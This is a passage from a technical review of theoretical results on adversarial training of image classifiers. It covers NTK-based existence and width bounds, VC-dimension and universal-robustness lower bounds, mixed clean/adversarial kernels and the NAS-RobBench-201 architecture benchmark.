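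The intervals are loose at that radius, as a rough calculation shows. With standard Gaussian weights, $\|w_r\|_1$ is about 0.8 × 784 ≈ 626, so each neuron's input can shift by about 25 in either direction. That input is typically about 9 in size, since a digit image has a length of about 9. Nearly all supporting neurons then count as off and nearly all opposing ones as strongly on, which puts $\underline u_i$ near $-12.5\sqrt m$, or about −3,500 at a width of 80,000. People who use IBP usually start with ρ = 0 and raise it gradually, which keeps this term out of the initial loss. Wang and colleagues hold ρ fixed in both their proof and their experiments, and leave the effect of a gradual increase to future work.

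## Whether a robust network exists near initialisation, and how wide it must be

The convergence theorems compare the result of adversarial training with $W^*$, the network with the lowest robust loss within distance $R$ of the starting weights. A second proof must show that $W^*$ is robust and how large $R$ needs to be for this, since the required width depends on $R$.

Some datasets allow no robust classifier. If two images with different labels are less than 2ρ apart, some input lies within ρ of both and cannot receive both labels. All the results below therefore assume that perturbation sets with different labels do not touch.

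### From a robust function to a robust network

Gao and colleagues prove that a robust network exists near initialisation for a two-layer architecture whose neurons come in pairs, with equal starting weights and opposite output signs. The output then starts at exactly zero, so the linearised network has no constant term.

In the infinite-width limit, the functions that this linear model can produce by moving its weights a finite distance form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the NTK. It contains every finite sum $h(x)=\sum_t a_t\Theta(x,x_t)$ and the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm of h is given by

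$$\|h\|^2=\sum_{s,t}a_s a_t\,\Theta(x_s,x_t),$$

and it equals the shortest distance the weights must travel for the linearised network to compute h. A robust function with a small norm therefore corresponds to a robust network close to initialisation.

Nearly identical inputs cause tiny eigenvalues, but these make the norm large only when the inputs need different outputs. All the inputs in one perturbation set share a label, so a smooth function can fit them together.

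Gao and colleagues assume that for any ε > 0 the RKHS contains a function within ε of the correct label at every allowed perturbation of every training example. This holds if the kernel is universal, meaning that functions in its RKHS can approximate any continuous function on the unit sphere arbitrarily closely. They then prove that there is a radius R, which depends on the data, the perturbation sets and ε but not on the width, such that at a width of order $R^4/\varepsilon^2$, with probability at least 0.99, the ball of radius R contains a network with robust loss at most ε.

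The proof first replaces the robust function with a nearby one of the form

$$h(x)=\int c(w)\cdot x\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,dw .$$

This is an infinitely wide linearised network in which $c(w)$ prescribes how the neurons that start at $w$ move. Its size, $B$, is the largest value of $\|c(w)\|/p(w)$, where $p$ is the Gaussian density of the starting weights.

A real network has only m neurons, whose starting weights are random draws from p. If each neuron moves in proportion to $c(w_j)/p(w_j)$, the network reproduces h on average over the draws. Gao and colleagues show that the largest error on the sphere is of order $B\sqrt{d/m}$.

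Each neuron moves a distance of order $B/\sqrt m$, so the whole weight matrix moves a distance of order $B$, and $R$ must be of this order. The real network differs from its linearisation by order $B^2/\sqrt m$, and keeping this difference below $\varepsilon$ requires a width of order $R^4/\varepsilon^2$. Keeping the sampling error below $\varepsilon$ also requires a width of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, so the width in the theorem is enough only if $R^2$ is at least of order $d$.

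### Why the bounds can grow exponentially with dimension

The existence theorem gives no value for R, and universality puts no limit on it. To get an explicit bound, Gao and colleagues worked through one activation function, the quadratic ReLU, which squares positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The required width is of order

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^{d+1}}\log\frac1\varepsilon,$$

where C depends on the data and the perturbation sets. For ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the power of ε alone is $10^{3073}$.

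The exponent comes from turning a bound on the average error into a bound on the worst-case error. Gao and colleagues start from a known approximation theorem that controls the average squared error over the sphere. If the approximation is wrong by ε at a single point and its slope is bounded, it is wrong by at least ε/2 over a patch whose radius is proportional to ε. In d dimensions that patch covers a fraction of the sphere of order $\varepsilon^{d-1}$, so it adds only about $\varepsilon^{d+1}$ to the average squared error. An attacker can search for even a very small patch, so the average squared error must fall below about $\varepsilon^{d+1}$ to rule it out, and the required width grows in inverse proportion to that error.

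The RKHS norm, which enters through C, can also be exponentially large. Gao and colleagues use a result that bounds a function's norm by a multiple of its largest derivative, counting all derivatives up to an order of at least (d + 3)/2. For d = 3,072, that order is at least 1,538. If a function is flat around one example and switches to another label over a distance of 0.5, its 1,538th derivative reaches at least $2^{1538}$, or about $10^{463}$. The result only bounds the norm from above, so a robust function with a much smaller norm may exist. Gao and colleagues present these bounds as qualitative guidance and expect the true radius to be smaller. They suggest that data with few underlying degrees of freedom might allow a better bound.

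### Building a robust function from separated data

Zhang and colleagues avoid the exponential dependence on dimension by constructing a robust function explicitly. Their inputs have length 1, their labels lie between −1 and 1, and the attacker may move an input by up to ρ in the ℓ2 norm. Let δ be the smallest distance between any two training inputs, including inputs with the same label. The separation γ is any positive number with

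$$\gamma\le\delta(\delta-2\rho),$$

so the radius must be less than δ/2.

The robust function puts one bump around each training example:

$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,q(x_i\cdot x).$$

Ideally q would be a step function, equal to 1 when x is an attacked version of $x_i$ and 0 when x is an attacked version of any other example. For vectors of length 1, the inner product is $u\cdot v=1-\|u-v\|^2/2$. An attacked version of $x_i$ therefore has an inner product of at least $1-\rho^2/2$ with $x_i$, and at most $1-(\delta-\rho)^2/2$ with every other training input. The distance between these two values is

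$$\frac{(\delta-\rho)^2-\rho^2}{2}=\frac{\delta(\delta-2\rho)}{2},$$

which explains the definition of γ. The step has to happen within this gap.

A step function is hard to build from a network near initialisation, but a polynomial is easier. Zhang and colleagues replace the step with a polynomial that stays within ε/(3N) of the correct value on both sides of the gap. The N small errors then add up to at most ε/3. The degree of the polynomial is at most

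$$D=\frac{24}{\gamma}\ln\frac{48N}{\varepsilon},$$

and its coefficients are at most of order $2^{6D}/\gamma$. A narrower gap needs a steeper polynomial, with a higher degree and larger coefficients. Zhang and colleagues then show that a wide ReLU network near initialisation can approximate $f^*$ over all allowed inputs, and that the weights must move further if the coefficients are larger.

The required width is polynomial in d and $(N/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$. The radius R of the ball is polynomial in $(N/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$, and training takes on the order of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps. If γ is fixed, the width and running time grow only polynomially with the number of examples and the dimension. This result greatly improves on the $1/\varepsilon^{d+1}$ bound and applies to the ordinary ReLU.

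The required width still depends exponentially on 1/γ, and Zhang and colleagues leave removing this exponential dependence as an open problem. They write that the width would ideally become polynomial in 1/γ as ρ approaches zero, as it is in ordinary training. Polynomials of much lower degree will not solve this, because an earlier lower bound nearly matches the degree of those they use.

Whether γ is large enough depends on the data. For random inputs in their setting, δ is about 1.22, which gives γ ≈ 1.4 with a radius of 1/20. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues plotted the distance from each of 500 random training images to its nearest neighbour, and judged that only a very small fraction were too close. But δ is the smallest distance between any two inputs, so a single pair of near-duplicate images can bring γ close to zero or make it negative. Zhang and colleagues suggest leaving such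 images out of the training set and counting them as errors.

### Why robust fitting can need more capacity

A network can also be too small for any choice of weights to make it robust, whether or not they are near initialisation. Gao and colleagues measure capacity by the VC dimension. A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points ±1, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

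A class needs a VC dimension of at least N to fit any N points in the ordinary sense. A four-layer network with order N parameters can do this, and its VC dimension is at most of order N log N. Robust fitting also requires the right label throughout the ball of radius ρ around each point. Gao and colleagues prove that a class that can do this for any N points more than 2ρ apart, with any labels, has a VC dimension of at least order Nd.

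The proof constructs Nd/2 points that such a class must shatter. It takes N/2 cluster centres $c_i$ spaced 6ρ apart and places d points $c_i+s\,e_j$ around each one, where $e_j$ is the unit vector along coordinate j and s is a small distance. It then gives all Nd/2 points arbitrary labels $y_{ij}=\pm1$.

In cluster i, the hyperplane through $c_i$ perpendicular to the vector $(y_{i1},\dots,y_{id})$ separates the positive points from the negative ones, and each point is at distance $s/\sqrt d$ from it. We can place a ball of radius ρ on each side, almost touching the hyperplane at $c_i$. Because the surface of each ball is nearly flat close to $c_i$, one ball contains all the positive points in the cluster and the other contains all the negative ones if $s<2\rho/\sqrt d$.

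This gives N disjoint balls. We take their centres as training points and give each centre the same label as the points its ball covers. By assumption, some classifier in the class is correct throughout every ball, so it is correct on all Nd/2 points. The labels were arbitrary, so the class shatters the whole set.

The argument relies on pairs of balls that almost touch. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) derived the lower bound on the VC dimension for balls that are further apart. Let κ be the attack radius divided by half the smallest distance between differently labelled examples, so the balls touch at κ = 1. The bound becomes $N/(1-\kappa^2)$, which reaches order Nd only when $\kappa\ge\sqrt{1-1/d}$. For d = 3,072, that requires κ ≥ 0.9998. At κ = 0.5, the bound is only a third higher than N.

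VC dimension also differs from the number of parameters. For a network with p parameters and H layers, it is at most of order $Hp\log p$. At a fixed depth, a VC dimension of Nd therefore requires about Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Deeper networks can use their parameters more efficiently. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) shows that a network can fit N points, without requiring robustness, with only about $\sqrt N$ parameters.

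### The universal law of robustness

The VC argument concerns a class that can fit every well-separated dataset, including unusual ones built for the proof. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound for typical random data. They measure robustness by the function's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of the change in output to the ℓ2 distance between inputs.

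Their law makes three assumptions:

- The model has p parameters of at most polynomial size, and its output changes in a controlled way when they do.
- The inputs, scaled to length about 1, satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes almost the same value at nearly all of them. Points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, and mixtures of such distributions also qualify.
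- The labels contain noise, with average variance ν² > 0 given the input.

If a function in the class has a mean squared training error of at most $\nu^2-\Delta$, so that it fits some of the noise, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\Delta}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}} .$$

The proof is a counting argument with random signs as labels. It starts with one function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before the data are drawn. By isoperimetry, this function cannot be near +1 on a substantial share of inputs and near −1 on another. One of the two regions has probability below about $e^{-d/L^2}$, so the function fits all N points with probability at most about $e^{-Nd/L^2}$. A model with p parameters can produce roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, up to logarithms in the exponent, so p must be at least about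 $Nd/L^2$ for any of them to fit the data.

The law is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke fit random points on a sphere with a sum of bumps, one around each training point, much like the function of Zhang and colleagues. Their sum has a Lipschitz constant of order 1, and storing the inputs and labels takes N(d + 1) numbers. A model of that size can therefore be smooth enough, but this one isn't a network near its initialisation.

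Without assuming isoperimetry, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves only a bound of $\sqrt{N/p}$, and a second bound of $N^{1/d}$ for functions with any number of parameters. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, the second bound is about 1.004, ignoring constants, so it excludes almost nothing. The law also does not apply to a network whose training stops at the noise level.

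Bubeck and Sellke compared their prediction with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached 95% at around 3 × 10⁶. They assumed that MNIST has an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives a prediction of 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. They call the comparison highly speculative, because the effective dimension is a guess and the experiments measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks rather than Lipschitz constants.

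Fitting the training set smoothly doesn't ensure robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, show that a function must have a higher robust loss on new data than on its training set if it fits below the noise level and is smooth enough relative to ρ. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that, for some well-separated classification problems, mild overparameterisation gives high robust training accuracy, but closing the gap to robust test accuracy requires a network exponentially large in d.

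### Random features and the tangent kernel

The universal law is a necessary condition, so a model with more than Nd parameters may still be fragile. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, asked when extra parameters are sufficient. They studied two linear models after ordinary training, with no attacker involved, and measured the sensitivity

$$S(z)=\|z\|\,\|\nabla_z f(z)\|$$

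at a random test input z. Multiplying S by the attack radius as a fraction of the input's length gives the largest change in output, to first order. A model counts as robust if S stays bounded as the problem grows.

The random-features model is a two-layer network that trains only its output weights and keeps its hidden weights at their random initial values. Bombari and colleagues prove that, with noisy labels, its sensitivity is at least of order $N^{1/6}$ at any width. The sensitivity depends on the overlap between the features at $z$ and those of the training inputs, which grows in proportion to the width, and on the inverse of the kernel matrix, which shrinks in the same proportion. The width therefore cancels, leaving a lower bound of order $d/\sqrt N$. This bound is larger than $N^{1/6}$ because the theorem assumes that $N(\log N)^3$ is much smaller than $d^{3/2}$. The theorem also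 assumes that the activation function has a non-zero average slope under a Gaussian input, as tanh does.

The NTK model gives the opposite answer. It trains the hidden weights of a linearised two-layer network, so it has p = md parameters. For an even activation function, one with σ(−z) = σ(z), Bombari and colleagues prove that

$$S(z)=O\!\left(\log m\,\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}}\right).$$

This matches the universal law up to a logarithm, so about Nd parameters are both necessary and sufficient here. The proof requires m to be at least of order N and at most of order d. It also relies on the activation being even, and attacks succeed on other networks near initialisation.

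In experiments on synthetic data with the NTK model, the sensitivity kept falling with width for σ(z) = z². For tanh, which is not even, it levelled off at a value about ten times higher. A difference remained with images from two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. Bombari and colleagues suspect that an even activation is essential but have not proved it.

### The bounds for 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions

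For CIFAR-10, Nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸, and the usual attack budget corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of about ρ = 0.06 for inputs of length 1. If no two training images are closer than δ = 0.5 at that scale, and the closest pair has different labels, then κ = 0.06/0.25 = 0.24 and γ = 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19. This separation is assumed, and real near-duplicates would make it smaller. The table sets ε = 0.1 and ignores constants and logarithmic factors, except in the polynomial of Zhang and colleagues.

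| Result | Type of condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, VC dimension when balls almost touch | necessary to fit every dataset | Nd/2 ≈ 7.7 × 10⁷ |
| Kim and colleagues, VC dimension at κ = 0.24 | necessary to fit every dataset | 53,000 |
| Kim and colleagues, parameters at κ = 0.24 | necessary to fit every dataset | κ²d² ≈ 5 × 10⁵ |
| Bubeck and Sellke, parameters for Lipschitz constant 1 | necessary for typical noisy data | Nd ≈ 1.5 × 10⁸ |
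| Kim and colleagues, parameters at κ = 0.24 | sufficient, with weights anywhere | Nd²κ⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| Gao and colleagues, width with quadratic ReLU | sufficient, near initialisation | 10³⁰⁷³ × C |
| Zhang and colleagues, bound on polynomial coefficients | sufficient, near initialisation | about 10³⁹⁰⁰ |

A two-layer network with 1.5 × 10⁸ hidden weights has a width of 50,000, which is easy to build. At this radius, the universal law requires far fewer parameters. If a function fits labels of ±1 exactly and has a Lipschitz constant below 1/ρ ≈ 17, no attack within ρ can change the sign of its output on a training image. The law allows such a function once the number of parameters p exceeds about Ndρ², or 5.5 × 10⁵. The usual figure of Nd applies to functions so smooth that only perturbations about as large as the image itself could change the sign.

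The sufficient conditions near initialisation require widths far beyond those of any real network. The bound of Zhang and colleagues is the larger one here because γ is small, although it is the one that grows polynomially with dimension. Their coefficient bound would still be around 10⁵³⁰ for the random inputs with γ ≈ 1.4. Neither figure shows that a robust network near initialisation has to be this wide, since both come from one particular construction.

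Neither theorem of Bombari and colleagues covers CIFAR-10, where the number of training images N is 16 times the number of coordinates d. Their result on random features requires $N(\log N)^3$, about 6 × 10⁷ here, to be much smaller than $d^{3/2}$, which is about 1.7 × 10⁵. Their NTK result guarantees robustness only if the width is well above N but at most of order d, which requires N to be well below d.

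## How a mixed clean and adversarial loss becomes one kernel

The theorems so far concern training on attacked inputs alone, but a trainer can also keep some weight on the clean inputs, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with their even split. Wu and colleagues analyse every such mixture at once. Their objective is

$$(1-\beta)\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(y_i f(x_i;W)\big)\;+\;\beta\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(y_i f(A(W,x_i);W)\big),$$

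with labels of ±1 and the logistic loss $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, and β = 1 gives purely adversarial training. The radius ρ is in the ℓ2 norm, for inputs of length 1.

The analysis is meant to help with neural architecture search (NAS), the automated comparison of many network designs, which takes a lot of computation when every candidate needs adversarial training. A kernel depends only on the design, the data and the starting weights, so it could help pick out promising designs before any training. The theory covers fully connected networks with at least three layers, optional skip connections (which pass a layer's input directly to its output) and any activation function with bounded slope. A corollary extends it to convolutional networks.

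### Adding the gradients before multiplying them

Take one training example x with label y, and write x′ for its attacked version. The gradient of this example's share of the objective is

$$y\Big[(1-\beta)\,\ell'\big(yf(x)\big)\,\nabla_W f(x)+\beta\,\ell'\big(yf(x')\big)\,\nabla_W f(x')\Big].$$

When training starts, both outputs are close to zero and both slopes ℓ′ are close to −1/2. The slopes then come out as a common factor, and the example pushes the weights along a single averaged direction,

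$$(1-\beta)\,\nabla_W f(x)+\beta\,\nabla_W f(x').$$

Let J be the matrix whose columns are the weight gradients at the N clean inputs, and $\hat J$ the same matrix for the attacked inputs, both computed at the starting weights. The averaged directions are the columns of the joint Jacobian $J_{\text{all}}=(1-\beta)J+\beta\hat J$. A tangent kernel matrix contains the inner products of such columns, so we multiply the joint Jacobian by its own transpose:

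$$J_{\text{all}}^{\top}J_{\text{all}}=(1-\beta)^2J^{\top}J+\beta(1-\beta)\big(J^{\top}\hat J+\hat J^{\top}J\big)+\beta^2\hat J^{\top}\hat J.$$

For a very wide network with suitably scaled gradients, each product approaches a kernel matrix, which gives

$$K_{\text{all}}=(1-\beta)^2K+\beta(1-\beta)\big(\bar K+\bar K^{\top}\big)+\beta^2\hat K.$$

The clean kernel $K$ has entries $k(x_i,x_j)$, where $k$ is the kernel function, and the robust kernel $\hat K$ has entries $k(x_i',x_j')$, where $x_i'$ is the attacked version of $x_i$. The cross kernel $\bar K$ compares clean inputs with attacked ones and has entries $k(x_i,x_j')$. It is not symmetric, because attacking only example $j$ differs from attacking only example $i$, but adding its transpose gives a symmetric matrix. At β = 0.5, the clean and robust kernels each have a weight of one quarter, and the cross terms make up the remaining half.

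The cross terms distinguish $K_{\text{all}}$ from a simple weighted average of the clean and robust kernels. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$(1-\beta)K+\beta\hat K-K_{\text{all}}=\beta(1-\beta)\big(K+\hat K-\bar K-\bar K^{\top}\big).$$

The bracket is the limit of $(J-\hat J)^{\top}(J-\hat J)$, which has no negative eigenvalues. Mixing therefore never makes the kernel larger than the weighted average, and makes it smaller wherever the attack changes the gradient. This happens because averaging two vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector.

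Using a common slope for the clean and attacked inputs is an approximation that gets worse during training. Suppose $yf$ has reached 2 at the clean input and 0.5 at the attacked one. The slopes are then −0.12 and −0.38, so at β = 0.5 the attacked gradient has 76% of the total weight instead of half. A kernel with a fixed β does not include this shift. Following training exactly would require the errors at all 2N clean and attacked inputs and a matrix with twice as many rows and columns.

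The attacked inputs in $K_{\text{all}}$ also come from the start of training, because Wu and colleagues define x′ in the kernel as the worst allowed point against the network's initial weights. A different random draw of weights gives a different initial function with different worst points, so the robust and cross kernels, unlike the clean kernel, still depend on the draw at infinite width. Attacks late in training also exploit what the network has learned about which direction leads towards the other class, and an untrained network has no such information.

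### What the joint kernel fits, and why a second attack appears

The formula that goes with the joint Jacobian is

$$F(x)=f(x;W_0)+\big\langle(1-\beta)\nabla_W f(x;W_0)+\beta\nabla_W f(x';W_0),\;W-W_0\big\rangle.$$

Wu and colleagues call F the linearised network, but for β > 0 it is not the Taylor expansion $f^{\text{lin}}$ of the network at x. If the initial outputs are zero, it equals

$$F(x)=(1-\beta)f^{\text{lin}}(x)+\beta f^{\text{lin}}(x').$$

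Fitting F to a label therefore fixes only the weighted average of the clean and attacked outputs, so the two can differ. At β = 0.5, outputs of 3 on the clean input and −1 on the attacked input average to the correct label of +1, even though the attack has succeeded.

The same formula brings a second attack into the analysis of robust accuracy. F combines the gradient at whatever input it receives with the gradient at an attacked version of that input. To study clean accuracy, one evaluates it at x, which brings in x and x′. To study robust accuracy, one evaluates it at x′, and the formula then also needs an attacked version of x′. Call this point x″. The joint Jacobian becomes $(1-\beta)\hat J+\beta\hat J_2$, where $\hat J_2$ has the gradients at the twice-attacked inputs as its columns, and multiplying it out gives

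$$\widetilde K_{\text{all}}=(1-\beta)^2\hat K+\beta(1-\beta)\big(\bar K_2+\bar K_2^{\top}\big)+\beta^2\hat K_2,$$

where $\bar K_2$ has entries $k(x_i',x_j'')$ and $\hat K_2$ has entries $k(x_i'',x_j'')$.

The point x″ lies within ρ of x′, so it can be up to 2ρ away from the original example. Wu and colleagues call it stronger adversarial data and connect it to a one-step training method that avoids catastrophic overfitting by allowing perturbations beyond the usual radius, but the training algorithm in their theorem never uses x″. The second attack arises from reusing F. Linearising the network directly at x′ would need only the gradient at x′.

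### The two generalisation bounds

The theorem bounds the error rate on new data. Let L be the number of layers. If the network is wide enough, and ρ and β meet the conditions of the proof, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights

$$\text{clean error}\;\le\;\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{L^2\,y^{\top}K_{\text{all}}^{-1}y}{N}}\right)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right),$$

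where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The bound on the robust error is the same with $\widetilde K_{\text{all}}$ in place of $K_{\text{all}}$. In these formulas y is the vector of all N labels.

The quantity $y^{\top}K^{-1}y$ measures how hard the labels are for the kernel. It is the squared RKHS norm of the smallest function that fits every label exactly, or equivalently the squared distance that the weights of the linearised model must travel to fit them. If the kernel matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ with unit eigenvectors $v_k$, then

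$$y^{\top}K^{-1}y=\sum_{k}\frac{(v_k\cdot y)^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Labels that follow the patterns with large eigenvalues add little to the sum, while different labels on nearly identical inputs add a lot. An attack that moves examples of different classes closer together therefore increases the sum.

The bound is useful only if $y^{\top}K^{-1}y$ grows more slowly than N. For random labels it grows at least in proportion to N, so the bound does not shrink as N grows, which is correct since random labels leave nothing to learn. For N = 50,000 and L = 3, the main term is below 1 only if $y^{\top}K^{-1}y$ is below about 5,600, even before the hidden factors are included. One of these factors arises because the logistic loss is not small when the output equals the label. In the proof, the averaged output must therefore reach about $\tfrac12\log N$ in size, or 5.4 for this N, which multiplies the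 squared distance by about 29.

Wu and colleagues also give a simpler version based on the smallest eigenvalue, using $y^{\top}K^{-1}y\le N/\lambda_{\min}$. N then cancels, and the main term becomes $L/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$. The smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed the average diagonal entry of the matrix, so if the diagonal entries are about 2 and L = 3, the main term is at least about 2.1. This does not restrict the error rate, which cannot exceed 1 anyway. The smallest eigenvalue might still help to rank architectures, but it cannot guarantee that any of them is accurate.

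### One pass through the data

The training algorithm in the theorem draws a new example at each step, uses it once, and stops after N steps. Each example's error is measured before the network trains on it, so the average of these errors estimates the error on new data. As in the convergence proofs, the regret argument bounds this average by the loss of a comparison network plus a small remainder.

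The algorithm returns one of the N successive sets of weights, chosen uniformly at random, and the theorem bounds the expected error over that choice, which includes early weights that have hardly been trained. In practice, people pass through the same data dozens of times and use weights from near the end of training. The theorem does not cover these repeated passes, which allow a network to fit its training examples much better than new ones, so it does not address robust overfitting.

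For β above zero, the proof has a further weakness. The comparison network needs a low loss at the clean input x, but the proof constructs it so that the averaged output F has the right sign and size. In a very wide network that starts with zero output, the true output at x differs from F(x) by

$$\beta\,\big\langle\nabla_W f(x;W_0)-\nabla_W f(x';W_0),\;W^*-W_0\big\rangle.$$

Wu and colleagues let each layer move by up to $R/\sqrt m$ and bound this gap by order $R/\sqrt m$. The bound holds because their network's weights are scaled so that such a movement changes any output by only order $R/\sqrt m$. But if $R$ stays fixed as the width grows, every output in the initialisation ball shrinks to zero, and no network there can fit the labels. Multiplying the output by $\sqrt m$ lets the network fit them, but it also multiplies the gap by $\sqrt m$, so the gap no longer vanishes with width.

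At β = 0, the gap is exactly zero, and the clean bound reduces to a known result for ordinary training. For other values of β, it seems safer to treat both bounds as approximations that are reasonable when the attack barely changes the weight gradients.

### An example with two training points

An example with two training points shows how the kernels combine. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 with labels +1 and −1, and let the attack rotate each of them by 0.2 radians towards the other. The straight-line distance from each point to its attacked version is 2 sin(0.1) ≈ 0.2, so ρ ≈ 0.2.

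For the kernel we use the infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019), which trains both layers. For two unit vectors at an angle θ,

$$k(\theta)=\frac{2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta+\sin\theta}{\pi}.$$

An input compared with itself gives k(0) = 2. The other values we need are as follows.

| Pair | Angle in radians | k |
|---|---|---|
| a point and its own attacked version | 0.2 | 1.899 |
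| the two clean points | π/2 ≈ 1.571 | 0.318 |
| one clean point and the other attacked point | π/2 − 0.2 ≈ 1.371 | 0.536 |
| the two attacked points | π/2 − 0.4 ≈ 1.171 | 0.782 |

At β = 0.5, each diagonal entry of $K_{\text{all}}$ is (2 + 2 × 1.899 + 2)/4 ≈ 1.949, and each off-diagonal entry is (0.318 + 2 × 0.536 + 0.782)/4 ≈ 0.543. For a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with equal diagonal entries, the label vector (1, −1) is an eigenvector whose eigenvalue is the diagonal entry minus the off-diagonal one. The squared length of the label vector is 2, so

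$$y^{\top}K_{\text{all}}^{-1}y=\frac{2}{1.949-0.543}\approx1.42.$$

The same calculation gives 2/(2 − 0.318) ≈ 1.19 at β = 0 and 2/(2 − 0.782) ≈ 1.64 at β = 1.

The next table also gives the linearised network's outputs for $x_1$ after the weights move the shortest distance that makes the averaged output equal the label. The outputs for $x_2$ have the opposite sign. The last column uses the twice-attacked kernel and assumes the second attack rotates each point by another 0.2 radians in the same direction.

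| β | $y^{\top}K_{\text{all}}^{-1}y$ | Output at the clean point | Output at the attacked point | $y^{\top}\widetilde K_{\text{all}}^{-1}y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 2.21 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 2.88 |

At β = 0.5, the clean and adversarial outputs average to 1, but neither equals 1. The clean output differs from the average by 0.08, which is the gap in the proof. More width would not reduce this gap, because the kernel is already that of an infinitely wide network.

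More weight on the adversarial loss raises the output at the attacked point from 0.81 to 1.00, as intended. But both bounds get worse as β grows, so even the robust bound is lowest at β = 0. The bounds depend on how far the weights must move, and they must move farther to fit the attacked points because those points are closer together. The formula doesn't include the gain in output at the attacked point.

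This does not contradict the theorem, because an upper bound can rise while the true error falls, but it means these bounds cannot be used to choose β. In practice, moving from ordinary to adversarial training has a large effect. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) note in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* that thousands of ordinarily trained image networks had accuracies near zero under PGD at a radius of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

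The numbers also depend on the direction of the attack. If the attack rotated the points away from each other, $y^{\top}K_{\text{all}}^{-1}y$ at β = 1 would be about 1.00, lower than for clean training. In thousands of dimensions, an attack on an untrained network moves each point in a direction nearly perpendicular to the other point, so the value stays near 1.2 for every β. Since the theorem's kernels use attacks on the untrained network, they may reflect little of the crowding between classes that this example illustrates.

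### The test on 6,466 architectures

To test whether such kernels predict anything about real networks, Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called NAS-RobBench-201. Each network repeats a small cell with six connections. Each connection is one of five operations: a large or small convolution, average pooling, a skip connection, or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations but only 6,466 different networks.

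They trained every one of these architectures at β = 1 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and a reduced version of ImageNet with 16 × 16 images in 120 classes. Training used Mądry and colleagues' PGD setting for 50 epochs, with three random seeds. This took about 58,000 training runs and 107,000 GPU hours. *HERCULES* (2026), a survey of architecture search, describes the benchmark as a common framework for evaluating later work on robust architectures.

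At β = 1, $K_{\text{all}}$ is the robust kernel and $\widetilde K_{\text{all}}$ is the twice-attacked kernel. The theory therefore suggests that clean accuracy should follow the robust kernel, and robust accuracy the twice-attacked kernel. Wu and colleagues computed a score from the clean, robust and twice-attacked kernels of each untrained network, and compared the scores with accuracy after training using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

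As one would hope, scores from the robust kernels correlated notably more strongly with accuracy than scores from the clean kernel did, and the correlation was higher for accuracy under larger perturbations. Kernels built from FGSM examples generally predicted accuracy better than kernels built from PGD examples. This was less expected, because the theorem assumes the worst possible attack on the initial network, and PGD should come closer to that than FGSM's single step does.

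However, the benchmark is a weak test of a theory about robustness, because robustness and clean accuracy are closely correlated across its networks. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD is 0.985, so anything that predicts clean accuracy after adversarial training will also appear to predict robustness.

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper had earlier evaluated the same architectures after ordinary training, and Wu and colleagues compared the two benchmarks. Clean accuracy after ordinary training gives nearly the same ranking as PGD accuracy after adversarial training, with a correlation of 0.970. For PGD accuracy after ordinary training, the correlation is only 0.382, probably because most of those accuracies are close to zero and their order is largely noise.

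Ranking the architectures by accuracy on corrupted images also gives a similar order. For 14 of 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and snow, the correlation with PGD accuracy was between 0.92 and 0.99; for reduced contrast it was −0.57. Much of this agreement probably comes from architectures that are poor at everything. Among those with four of the six connections removed, the most robust reached 53.2% clean accuracy and 31.9% under PGD, compared with 79.5% and 48.3% for the most robust with none removed. The clean and robust rankings agree less closely among the best architectures, which are the ones a search has to select from.

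### What the kernel score measures

The score also differs from the quantity in the theorem's bound, $y^{\top}K^{-1}y$, which depends on the labels. Wu and colleagues first replace this quantity with the smallest eigenvalue, and then estimate that eigenvalue by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of the matrix. For a kernel matrix this equals $\sqrt{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$, so the largest eigenvalues dominate it. Feng and colleagues show in their derivation that the norm is only an upper limit on the smallest eigenvalue.

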